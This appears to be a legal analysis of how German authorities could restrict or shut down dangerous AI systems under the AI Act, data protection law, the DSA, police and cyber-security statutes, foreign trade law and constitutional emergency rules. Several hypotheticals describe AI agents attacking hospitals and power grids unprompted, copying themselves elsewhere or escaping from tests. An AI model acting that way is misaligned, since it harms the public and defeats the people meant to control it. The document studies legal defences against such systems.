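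Supervision of the public sector is also divided. If a state police force or a municipal hospital uses an AI system, the authority named in that state's law supervises it. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can enforce the Act against federal tax authorities. If they do not agree by the Bundesnetzagentur's deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which would then supervise its own administration. Before acting against any public body, an authority must let the body's own supervisors comment, except in urgent and certain other cases. It cannot fine public bodies.

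For sensitive uses, the KI-MIG creates a separate AI market surveillance chamber (KI-Marktüberwachungskammer). It covers high-risk systems in policing, migration, the courts and elections, including facial recognition for such purposes. The AI Act required Germany to give this task either to the data protection authorities or to a body with comparable independence. Under section 4 of the KI-MIG, the chamber acts "völlig unabhängig" (completely independently) and takes instructions from nobody. Yet its three members are the president and the two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, who otherwise work in a federal agency under ministerial supervision. They decide by simple majority and report to the Bundestag every year.

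Section 11 gives all these authorities the same basic powers under the AI Act and Articles 14 and 16 of Regulation 2019/1020. A small state authority can therefore order the same measures within its own field as the Bundesnetzagentur can. It may not have staff who can test a language model, but the Bundesgesetzblatt text lets the authorities call on the EU's scientific panel and the coordination centre in Bonn.

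Section 9 requires the authorities to tell each other about measures they plan in cases that concern several of them, and to involve data protection authorities and the Federal Cartel Office where their fields overlap. They may exchange trade secrets and personal data if this is strictly necessary for their work under the AI Act. If someone complains to the wrong authority, it must forward the complaint.

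### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the procedure in Articles 79 to 83 unchanged but postponed many of the duties that the procedure is meant to enforce.

For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or policing, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The legislature attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

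The postponement also covers Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, an authority would struggle to use Article 82 against a dangerous high-risk system, because the Act does not yet classify any system as high-risk. Article 80 has the same problem. The chamber for police and court systems must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027, about eight months before the high-risk duties it supervises begin.

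Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If a provider has put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply to that type of system only after a significant change in its design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold unchanged for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

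For now, an authority acting under the AI Act can mainly enforce the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Other product laws still apply. If a diagnostic program counts as a medical device, the authorities can stop it under medical device law without waiting until 2028.

Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 might fill part of the gap. It requires action against a product that breaks EU product rules or is liable to endanger the health or safety of its users, so danger alone appears to be enough. However, the stronger argument seems to be that an authority should not use this more general law to avoid Article 82 of the AI Act, which limits the Act's rule on compliant but dangerous systems to high-risk ones. The recitals of the Omnibus similarly forbid the AI Office to circumvent the limits on a specific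 power. Even if Article 16 did apply, it protects a product's users, while a hacking tool mostly endangers other people.

The second major change is that national authorities no longer supervise whether the providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

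The AI Office thus has stronger tools against a chatbot than against the model behind it. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including the power to inspect business premises in the EU. The next provisions expressly allow periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, but the Act does not clearly provide for such penalties in cases about models. If the AI Office wants to close ChatGPT in the EU, it may find an order against the product easier to enforce than one against the model, but it would still need a ground for the order in the rules on AI systems.

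### What the Bundesnetzagentur can still do about a frontier chatbot

The Bundesnetzagentur cannot order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the German market for breaking the AI Act. If it has sufficient reason to suspect a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to assess the matter. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and its reply does not itself restrict the system. If the AI Office later decides to ban or restrict the system in Germany, it must first notify the German authority. German officials can also help with inspections and carry out investigations in Germany on the AI Office's behalf.

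National authorities can, however, supervise a product that another company builds on the same model. If an insurer in Cologne buys access to a Claude model and uses it to build an assistant for customers, the insurer is the provider of that assistant. Depending on what the assistant does, BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur can order changes or take it off the market if it violates an Article 5 ban, for example by manipulating people in a harmful way. Some Microsoft products that use OpenAI's models appear to fall under national supervision for the same reason, unless they belong to a designated service such as the search engine Bing.

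National authorities also remain responsible for organisations that only use a chatbot, and the text in the Official Journal of the European Union confirms this for users outside the provider's own group. If an employer uses ChatGPT to read emotions from its staff's voices, which Article 5 generally forbids at work, the Bundesnetzagentur can order the employer to stop. ChatGPT and other employers' accounts would stay online.

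The AI Office's exclusive role also has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems connected with regulated products, safety components for critical infrastructure, systems for the courts, and certain systems from police, border or financial authorities and institutions. If OpenAI sold a safety controller for power grids that ran on its own model, the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore supervise it. The exception depends on what the system is for. A chatbot that could break into a power grid is not a safety component, so the AI Office would still supervise it.

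The German authority may need information about the model to assess a high-risk product. If it cannot get this information from the developer despite all reasonable efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on any information it considers relevant.

A single supervisor makes sense for a product that is the same in all 27 member states, especially since the AI Office already examines the model. But the company in Leipzig could face a German ban within five weeks, while a reply about a suspected breach involving ChatGPT may take four months. The argument that local regulators can act quickly on the most capable chatbots now depends mainly on laws other than the AI Act.

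### The Italian and Berlin cases

Data protection authorities have used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot serve a logged-in customer without processing personal data, so an order restricting that processing can close the whole service.

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had recently suffered a data leak. The Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no apparent legal basis for collecting masses of personal data for training, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

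In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to change. The company published more information about how it used data, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and introduced an age check for Italian users. The service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reacted differently. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind its chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. By then the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but removing an app from a store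 does not close its website or delete copies already installed.

The Berlin data protection authority also tried to stop DeepSeek. In May 2025 it asked the company to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or show that the transfers met European standards. When DeepSeek did none of this, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the apps to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that the data was protected in China to a standard comparable to the EU's.

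She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which lets anyone report illegal content to the companies that host it. This was a clever way to reach a provider without an office in the EU, since Apple and Google can hardly ignore European authorities. But a report is weaker than an order, because the two companies had to examine it promptly but could decide for themselves whether to remove the apps. They also had no control over DeepSeek's website or the weights of its main models, which DeepSeek had already published for anyone to download.

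A national authority could not easily repeat the Italian action against ChatGPT today. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act alone. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so the Irish authority now leads cases against the company. A German authority can still take urgent measures for its own territory, but only in exceptional circumstances and for no more than three months. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

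### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its provider must assess the service's systemic risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA has its own meaning of systemic risk, which includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors. The provider must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit.

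This also requires OpenAI to assess the dangers of a major new ChatGPT function before launching it, even if the function breaks no rule on AI systems. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT's agents much wider access to other people's computers, the Commission could ask to see the assessment and find the safeguards inadequate. It can demand data and inspect premises, and it can order interim measures if an apparent infringement threatens serious harm to users. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

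The Commission can seek to have the service cut off only after exhausting its other powers. It can then ask the authority in the provider's home state, which for OpenAI is Ireland, to go to court. The infringement must cause serious harm and amount to a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. The court can then restrict access for four weeks, and the restriction can be extended. The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's coordinator for the DSA, but in such a case it can only urge the Irish authority or the Commission to act. A separate crisis mechanism exists for extraordinary threats.

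The designation applies to the service, so it does not cover a company that uses the same GPT model through a programming interface. The Omnibus recitals make the DSA risk assessment and audit the starting point when Commission officials examine an AI system on a designated service. But officials may use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, the officials who supervise ChatGPT's model might be able to treat a worrying audit result only as a reason to ask OpenAI for the same information again.

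### Data protection law and catastrophic risk

Legislators wrote data protection law to give people rights over information about themselves, not to prevent pandemics or attacks on power grids. In the Italian case, ChatGPT came back with clearer notices and an age check, but the Garante had not asked OpenAI to make the model less capable. A model that designs viruses from genetic sequences might process no personal data, in which case a data protection authority could not prohibit it.

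An authority also cannot use a privacy fault as a pretext. German administrative law requires officials to use their discretion for the purpose of the statute that grants it. A court could annul a chatbot ban if the files showed that the authority had cited a poor privacy notice but acted because it feared cyberattacks. The company could also end the case by rewriting the notice, which would do nothing to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

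The objection is weaker where the dangerous behaviour itself involves personal data, because the data protection ground and the safety concern are then the same. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems will probably read or copy patient records. The GDPR requires whoever is responsible for the processing to keep it lawful and secure, so an authority could prohibit the agent's use on such systems until the operator can show that it stays within its limits. If the agent switches off a transformer station without touching anybody's data, the authority has no such ground.

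A data protection authority may be the first to discover a wider danger, for example while it investigates a leak. Section 9 of the KI-MIG allows it to share its findings with market surveillance authorities when their work under the AI Act strictly requires it. The Bundesnetzagentur may then exchange relevant observations with the authority responsible for the EU's cybersecurity rules on digital products. The BSI fills that role until the government formally names an authority, and its powers over networks apply whether or not a product broke the AI Act.

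## The case for German security law: police, cyber-security and foreign trade powers

The police can act when harm is likely, whereas a market surveillance authority usually has to find a rule that a company has broken. An AI agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers endangers patients whether or not its provider has complied with the AI Act, and the authorities could stop cyberattacks long before that Act existed. On this view, a government that fears a dangerous AI system should treat it like any other danger and decide later which product category it belongs to.

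No court has yet decided how German security law applies to an AI agent, so the answer has to come from the wording of the statutes and from court rulings on older dangers.

### A harmful agent in a Frankfurt data centre

Suppose a start-up rents servers in a Frankfurt data centre to run an AI agent, using a model whose weights anyone can download. The agent then starts breaking into hospital networks, although nobody told it to.

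Frankfurt lies in Hesse, so the Hessian police statute, the HSOG, applies. Its general clause, section 11, allows the authorities to take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security or order in an individual case. They can rely on it only where the statute has no more specific rule, such as the one on seizure. Civilian authorities, often the municipality, are the first responsible for most dangers. The police step in if those authorities cannot act in time, as would probably be the case at three in the morning.

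Public security covers the life, health, freedom and property of individuals, the functioning of the state, and the legal order as a whole. An attack on a hospital affects at least two of these. "Public order", meaning the unwritten rules of living together, would hardly matter here.

The danger must be concrete, which means that an official must predict, from the facts known at the time, that harm is sufficiently likely in the near future if nobody intervenes. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be. If the prediction proves wrong, the measure was still lawful if a reasonable official would have judged the situation the same way. If the facts support only a suspicion, officials may generally investigate and take provisional steps, such as disconnecting a server for a few hours while they read its logs.

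This test is easy to meet once the agent has started its attack, but much harder to meet beforehand. A laboratory result showing that a model can break into a simulated power grid does not show that a particular copy of it is about to break into a real one. The Federal Administrative Court faced a similar problem with dogs in 2002. Lower Saxony had restricted certain breeds by ordinance, although experts disagreed about whether breed made a dog dangerous. The court held that the police statute authorised action against dangers, but that the legislature had to decide on precautions against a risk that science could not yet assess. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of frontier models.

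Some states have lowered the threshold. In Bavaria, the police may act on an "impending danger" to important interests before the danger is concrete. They still need facts that point to a serious attack of a recognisable kind, so a model's general capabilities would not be enough.

The police must then decide whom to address. An agent cannot receive an order, so they have to find a person or company behind it. The HSOG provides for three groups:

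- Under section 6, anyone whose conduct causes the danger is responsible, whether or not they are at fault. This would be the start-up, which launched the agent and connected it to the internet.
- Under section 7, whoever controls a dangerous thing is responsible for its condition. Software is not a thing in this sense, but the server it runs on is. A data-centre operator that owns and runs the server is therefore responsible even if it had no idea what its customer was doing.
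- Under section 9, the authorities may call on a bystander if there is a present and considerable danger, if neither the people responsible nor the authorities themselves can avert it in time, and if the bystander can help without serious risk. Bystanders can claim compensation.

The line between the second and third groups depends on the contract. If the start-up brought its own machines and rents only space and electricity, it controls them, and the operator is closer to a bystander. The developer that published the weights is probably too remote to be responsible, because the start-up's decision to run the agent came between publication and the attack. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in a test in July. If that test had taken place in Frankfurt, the Hessian police could have ordered OpenAI to stop it, even though the model had no customers.

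When several parties are responsible, the authorities may choose the one that can end the danger fastest. That would usually be the data-centre operator, which has staff on duty at night and can disconnect a machine within minutes.

Any order must be proportionate, which means that it must help achieve its aim, that no milder measure would be equally effective, and that its burden must not be out of proportion to its benefit. Disconnecting one server is milder than removing it, and both are milder than shutting down a hall used by three hundred other customers. If the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, removing the first server no longer stops the attack, though it may preserve evidence.

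Section 40 allows seizure to avert a present danger, which is one where the harm has begun or is about to begin. If the operator refuses, the authorities can impose penalty payments, have a technician do the work at the operator's expense or, as a last resort, use force. They may need a judge's order to search the premises.

Police law can therefore deliver the fifth measure on the list of six, and sometimes the sixth, without any finding about the AI Act. It is less suitable as a permanent regime. An order under Hessian police law has no force in a data centre in Virginia, and the German constitution requires the legislature itself to regulate serious and recurring interferences with people's rights. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that police could rely on the general clause for a transitional period to keep a released offender under constant observation. The police could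 probably also use the clause for the first few cases of runaway agents. If such cases became routine, the legislature would have to pass a specific rule.

### What the BSI could already order

The BSI Act of 2 December 2025 gives the BSI several powers that apply to AI only because AI runs on computers. The mildest is a public warning, in which the agency can name a product and its manufacturer and advise people to stop using it. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI warned against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia upheld the warning. It accepted that, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer, a lack of trust in its manufacturer could amount to a security gap. An AI agent that reads its user's email and runs commands on their machine has similar access. A warning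 would not oblige anyone to stop using such an agent, but most hospitals would probably follow it to avoid having to justify ignoring it later.

The BSI can also issue binding orders. Under section 16, it can order telecoms companies to block or redirect harmful traffic or to help clean infected computers. Under section 17, it can order providers of digital services to fix poor security that creates considerable danger for many users. If attackers could easily take over a chatbot and use it to reach its customers' systems, the BSI could order the provider to secure it. Section 17 does not cover a chatbot that is secure but dangerous because of what it can do. Under section 18, the BSI can require manufacturers of IT products to help deal with serious security incidents at important companies and institutions.

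The Interior Ministry can also ban the use of "critical components", as Fiedler (2025) reported in *Cybersicherheit wächst* when the Bundestag passed the act. The rule grew out of the dispute over Chinese equipment in German mobile networks. The ministry addresses a ban to the operator of a critical facility, and its decision depends largely on whether the manufacturer is trustworthy.

An AI model could in principle be such a component, because the term covers software as well as hardware. But the product must be part of a critical facility, its failure or manipulation must be able to cause serious disruption or endanger public security, and the rules for the sector must classify the component or its function as critical. A Chinese model installed in a power grid's control system might meet these conditions once such a rule covered its function, but a chatbot that the grid company's press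 office uses to draft letters would not. It is less clear whether a model accessed over the internet would qualify, because EU cyber-security law distinguishes products from services, and remote access looks more like a service.

Even where the ban applies, it amounts only to the fourth measure on the list, because it requires one operator to stop using the model but allows everyone else to continue.

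### The cyber-defence law of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Bundestag passed the Act to Strengthen Cyber-security with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. The AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse*). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 20 November. In June, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt had described the act's purpose as a switch from reconnaissance to defence (Dobrindt, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*).

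The law takes effect the day after it is published in the Federal Law Gazette, and the authorities cannot use the new powers until then. It had not been published by 20 November, according to the investor report *Cyberabwehr* (2026), and apparently no publication had been announced by early December.

The federal government set out these powers in June in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). A committee amended the bill before the vote, so details may differ in the final text. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Wichtiger Schritt für mehr Schutz im Cyberraum*, the changes set clearer limits on defensive measures and widened the options against terrorist threats.

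**The BSI** gains the power to order domain name registries to redirect a name to another server, and a legal challenge does not suspend the order. Under a new paragraph of section 17, it can also have further service providers, which appear to include cloud and data-centre companies, block or redirect traffic to an address that it names. Both powers require a considerable danger to certain protected interests, such as the federal government's own networks. The Bundesregierung expects the BSI to use each power routinely, about 40 times a year.

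The agency can also require telecoms companies and commercial digital services to give it technical information about attacks, vulnerabilities and current threats. This power could cover a chatbot provider that has noticed customers using its model to prepare attacks. The provider has to hand over only information it already has, so the BSI cannot use this power to order a new safety test.

**The Federal Criminal Police Office** (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) receives the new task of averting attacks on IT security in three situations: when the danger is serious and requires joint action with foreign or international authorities, when it threatens the functioning of federal bodies, or when it affects Germany's defence or its position among other states. A single attack on a Hessian hospital, for example, remains a matter for the Hessian police, who can ask the BKA for technical help.

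Where the BKA is responsible, it may:

- prohibit the operation of an IT system from which the danger comes (section 68b of the BKA Act);
- restrict, block or redirect harmful traffic and record what it redirects, or order telecoms and digital companies to block or redirect it (section 68c);
- enter the system by technical means to read, delete or alter data connected with the attack, without the owner's knowledge if necessary (section 68d).

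It can also seize servers. The bill replaces the word *Sache* (thing) in the BKA's seizure rule with *Gegenstand* (object), which in German law can include intangible things. This could help the BKA secure a file of model weights without taking the machine that stores it, although the bill does not mention that example.

**The Federal Police** receive much the same three powers for their existing work, which includes protecting borders, railways, air traffic and federal institutions. If an AI agent attacked railway signalling, they could respond without waiting for the BKA.

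Under Section 68b, an official could prohibit a company from running an agent without having to show that it is a high-risk system or that a model exceeds a computing threshold. However, the law defines danger by reference to particular crimes that require intent, including data espionage, computer fraud and computer sabotage. If an agent breaks into a federal ministry and no human wanted it to, it is unclear whether anybody has committed computer sabotage.

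The law probably covers such an attack, although a strict reading would exclude it. Police law aims to prevent harm, and officials do not usually have to examine a person's state of mind before they stop it. The danger to the ministry is the same in both cases. But a company that wanted to resist an order would certainly argue for the strict reading. Parliament could have removed the doubt by referring to the outward elements of the crimes. The general clause in state law avoids this problem because it protects property and public institutions whether or not anyone commits a crime.

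The list of crimes also includes preparing an attack by producing or distributing software for that purpose. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this offence covers a program only if somebody developed or altered it with attacks in mind, not if it is merely suitable for them. A general-purpose model that is very good at finding security holes would therefore fall outside the offence, while a version that criminals had trained to break into banks could fall within it.

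Under section 68d, the BKA may delete malware "or other attack tools", and an AI agent that is attacking somebody fits that description. If the agent's weights also run a translation service for thousands of uninvolved people, deleting them would be hard to justify when blocking one account would be enough. The bill requires technical precautions to limit the intervention to data connected with the attack. It also requires officials to reverse their changes afterwards where possible, unless that would defeat the purpose.

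#### Systems abroad

Most attackers use servers outside Germany. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported Dobrindt as saying that anyone who attacked food supplies or blood banks must know that Germany would strike back, and that the aim was to destroy the attackers' digital infrastructure. It also reported that the authorities may intervene in "fremde Systeme" (systems belonging to others), a phrase that does not specify which country the systems are in.

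The bill's rules on the BKA do not mention where a server is located, but the government seems to have had foreign systems in mind, since the rules cover dangers that Germany can avert only together with foreign authorities and measures that may affect its relations with other states. A German statute can authorise a German official to act, but it cannot give another country's consent. If an agent runs in an American data centre, joint action with the American authorities is therefore legally the safest course. Failing that, the BKA can have German network companies block the agent's traffic, which protects computers in Germany but does not stop the agent from running.

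#### Duties, limits and criticism

Companies must help immediately when the police order them to block traffic or assist with an intervention. They may have to keep this secret, but a court must approve any secrecy beyond twelve months. A company that continues to operate a prohibited system faces a fine of up to €500,000. That could bankrupt a Frankfurt start-up but would hardly affect a large AI developer. The AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models would be a far greater threat to a large developer, because they can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

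Other duties apply without an individual order. Operators of critical facilities must send the BSI data on attacks and on whether their systems are working. Digital services must tell customers about security problems that stem from those customers' use of the service. An AI company that learned a customer's account had been hijacked might have to warn that customer.

The main safeguard applies to secret access to private computers, which requires an urgent danger to particularly important interests and normally a court order. These rules do not apply when the BKA prohibits a company from running a server. The main protection in that case is the general requirement of proportionality.

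Steffen Janich of the AfD argued in the debate that the state could not expect companies to switch off their systems for long periods, and that the BSI alone should hold the new powers, dpa-AFX reported. Daniel Baldy of the SPD replied that the bill did not provide for long shutdowns. But the June version sets no maximum duration, so Baldy's assurance holds only if the authorities lift a ban once the danger has passed. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens complained of duplicated structures. An AI agent that attacks a railway company and a federal ministry on the same night could indeed involve the BSI, the BKA, the Federal Police and several state forces. The Bundestag evidently saw the problem too and passed a resolution asking the government to make the National Cyber Defence Centre the main platform for coordination.

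Jan Krampe of the Left raised the objection that matters most for AI. To enter somebody's computer, the police may need a security hole the manufacturer has not yet closed, and every hole they keep secret also remains open to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Daniela Ludwig, parliamentary state secretary in the Interior Ministry, told the Bundesrat that AI makes such holes quicker to find, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*. She was arguing for the law, but faster discovery also makes it more likely that others will find a hole known only to the BKA.

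Industry supports the bill's aim but has concerns about the powers it would grant. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, said on the day of the vote that deep access to IT systems could create new security risks and heavy burdens for companies not involved in an attack. Bitkom's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), its response to the government's bill, had already criticised vague limits on responsibilities, oversight and consequences.

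The agencies will get their new powers before all of their new staff. The Bundesregierung estimates that the BKA needs 264 additional people for the new work, but plans only 105 of the posts for 2027 and spreads the rest over the following years. The BSI is to receive 21 new posts by 2030.

### Foreign trade powers

Most of the leading AI models come from the United States or China, so a German company that pays for access to one is usually buying a service from abroad. Such purchases fall under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz), which allows the government to restrict trade in goods, services and capital with other countries to protect essential security interests, among other reasons.

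Section 6 of that act allows the Economics Ministry, in agreement with the Foreign Office and the Finance Ministry, to issue an order prohibiting a transaction or requiring somebody to act if there is a danger in the individual case. Such an order lapses after six months at the latest. In April 2022 the ministry used this power to place Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of the Russian gas company, under the control of the Bundesnetzagentur as trustee. An order to a grid company to stop using a foreign AI service would be a much smaller intervention. The ministry would still need evidence that this particular use threatened Germany's security, and the company could argue that EU law leaves no room for a national order.

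The government can issue an ordinance under section 4 to impose a restriction that applies to everybody. It could, for example, prohibit operators of critical facilities from buying remote access to certain foreign models. This is the nearest that German security law comes to a general sales ban. But because the power depends on a cross-border transaction, it could not stop a German company from running a Chinese model on its own servers once the company has downloaded it.

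The government could also use these powers to restrict the transfer of a dangerous model from Germany to a buyer abroad, since the act treats software and technology as goods. Such a restriction would protect other countries more than Germany, and it would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

Investment screening is less relevant to AI than it sounds, although the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance specifically covers companies that develop certain self-improving AI products that could carry out automated cyberattacks, impersonate people to spread disinformation, or be used for surveillance. A buyer from outside the EU must notify the Economics Ministry and wait for clearance before acquiring at least 20 per cent of the voting rights in such a German company. The ministry can prohibit the deal or attach conditions, such as requiring the model weights to remain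 in Germany.

Screening thus lets the ministry control who owns a German AI company, but not what the company builds, so it does not cover a dangerous project with a purely German owner. The ministry also cannot use screening against OpenAI or DeepSeek merely for having German customers, because selling a subscription is not an investment. If a foreign company licensed the technology instead of buying the developer, the ministry would have to use an order or ordinance.

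### Plattner's objection

In October 2026 the president of the BSI, Claudia Plattner, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the usual political instruments were not enough for AI agents that act on their own. Presse Augsburg reported that she accused all the large US and Chinese providers of taking the security of their systems too lightly. She wanted regulation that went beyond voluntary commitments, and a body to check whether companies complied. She said the rules had to start with the technology: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task, and what it is allowed to do.

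A few weeks after Plattner spoke, parliament voted to give her agency and the federal police more powers. The new law gives officials more ways to stop an attack, but it does little to address her complaint, which concerns what they know about the attacker. In the Frankfurt case, the data centre has a contract with the start-up, so the police can find out within an hour whom to call. There is no such contract to follow when an agent has taken over computers belonging to a dentist in Kassel and a school in Lyon. The police can disconnect the dentist's computer, because whoever controls a dangerous machine is responsible for it, but the agent keeps running in Lyon and they still do not know who started it.

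If agents carried a reliable digital mark showing their owner and their permissions, officials could go straight to the person able to stop them. Police officers cannot require such marks by individual order, because the requirement would have to cover agents that have not yet harmed anyone. The June bill does not require them either. Marking would also miss some agents, because criminals would remove the mark and an agent that had escaped from a test might never have received one.

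## The case for emergency powers in Germany, and what the Basic Law allows

Suppose that on a January evening an AI agent that nobody admits to owning gets into the control systems of grid companies in Hesse, Thuringia, Bavaria and Lower Saxony. The power fails in all four states. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, and mobile phone masts stop working when their batteries run out. Each state's police may seize servers within that state, but the agent is running on machines in several states. The officers who could search for those machines are busy directing traffic because of the blackout.

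The best case for emergency powers is that ordinary law divides responsibility for dangers among authorities by subject and territory, and assumes that each authority has staff, working telephones and time to prepare an order. An attack on infrastructure in several states could leave them with none of these. Someone would then have to take command, draw on every police force and the army, and give companies orders without first settling who is responsible. A government that waited for four state ministries to agree might lose the hours in which it could still have contained the AI agent.

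No court has applied Germany's emergency provisions to an AI agent, so using them this way is a legal possibility for now. Its limits have to be worked out from the text of the Basic Law and from older cases about floods, terrorists and hijacked aircraft.

### Why there is no general state of emergency

Some constitutions let one person declare an emergency and then do whatever is necessary. Heike Krieger's *Notstand und gewaltenteilende Staatsstrukturen* (2010) describes Article 16 of the French constitution as the model case. The president must consult several office holders but needs nobody's consent. He can suspend fundamental rights and take over the work of parliament. French presidents have used the article only once, during the Algerian War. Under such a clause, a president could shut down an AI company's servers without needing a statute that allows it.

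Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution had a clause of this kind. Article 48 let the president take the measures necessary to restore public security and order, and suspend certain fundamental rights. The Reichstag could demand that he revoke these measures. In the early 1930s, governments without a parliamentary majority ruled largely by presidential decree under Article 48. The decree that suspended basic rights after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 was also based on it.

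The Basic Law of 1949 said almost nothing about war, because the Allies were then responsible for West Germany's security. The emergency constitution followed in 1968, when a grand coalition had the two-thirds majority needed to pass it. The plans had met years of protest, and according to Krieger the dispute made another general clause impossible. Parliament instead wrote several separate regimes, each with its own trigger and a limited list of consequences. The constitutional lawyer Kyrill-Alexander Schwarz (2025), in *Der wehrhafte und streitbare Verfassungsstaat*, concludes that the Basic Law tries to preserve its fundamental decisions even when an outside threat endangers the state's existence, and that it is not a constitution for the state of exception.

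Lawyers disagree about whether a desperate government could claim powers beyond the written rules, as Kai von Lewinski explains in *Der rechtliche Rahmen des äußeren Notstands*. He recalls the Hamburg flood of 1962, when Helmut Schmidt, then a member of the city government, called in the army although the constitution forbade its use at home. Von Lewinski thinks cyberwar and hybrid attacks may likewise produce situations in which the existing rules do not work.

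That is a weak basis for an order to an AI company. Under Article 87a, the armed forces may now be used for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. An order that burdens a company also needs a basis in statute. The flood also supports the opposite conclusion, because parliament later added the missing rule to Article 35. The table follows the German text in *Grundgesetz* (2025), published by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), and the English translation on Legislationline.

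| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster (Article 35) | A natural disaster or particularly grave accident | The affected state asks for help; if several states are in danger, the federal government can act by itself | The Bundesrat, where the federal government acted by itself |
| Internal emergency (Articles 91 and 87a(4)) | An imminent danger to the existence or the free democratic basic order of the federation or a state | The affected state asks for help; the federal government takes command if that state cannot or will not act | The Bundesrat; either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat for the use of troops |
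| State of tension (Article 80a) | Not defined | The Bundestag, by two-thirds of the votes cast | The Bundestag |
| Special consent to use particular defence laws (Article 80a) | Not defined | The Bundestag, usually by simple majority | The Bundestag |
| Alliance decision (Article 80a(3)) | A decision by a body of an alliance such as NATO | That body, with the federal government's consent | The Bundestag, by a majority of its members |
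| State of defence (Article 115a) | An armed attack on federal territory, or the immediate threat of one | The Bundestag, on the government's application, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members, with the Bundesrat's consent | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent |

### A blackout as a disaster

Article 35 is the easiest of these regimes to use because it requires no prior vote in parliament. If an accident affects one state, that state can call on the police of other states, the Federal Police, other authorities and the armed forces. If it endangers several states, the federal government can instruct state governments to lend police to other states. It can also send the Federal Police and soldiers to support the police.

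In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court used a definition of "particularly grave accident" taken from guidelines for the armed forces. The term means a large-scale harmful event that affects the public in a special way and results from human error or technical failure. Examples include a serious plane crash, a nuclear accident and a power cut that affects vital services. The court added that events caused on purpose can also qualify.

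The January blackout fits this definition well. The definition applies whether a criminal launched the agent, an engineer gave it the wrong permissions or it escaped from a test. The authorities also do not have to show that a state was involved, which is a great advantage when nobody knows where the agent came from. The BKA's new powers, by contrast, depend on crimes that require intent.

The government also does not have to wait for a blackout. According to the court, an accident can begin before it causes any damage, if the damage is almost certain to follow. If the agent already controls the switches in several substations and engineers expect it to open them within the hour, Article 35 probably applies. A laboratory report that a model could do this would fall far short of the court's standard.

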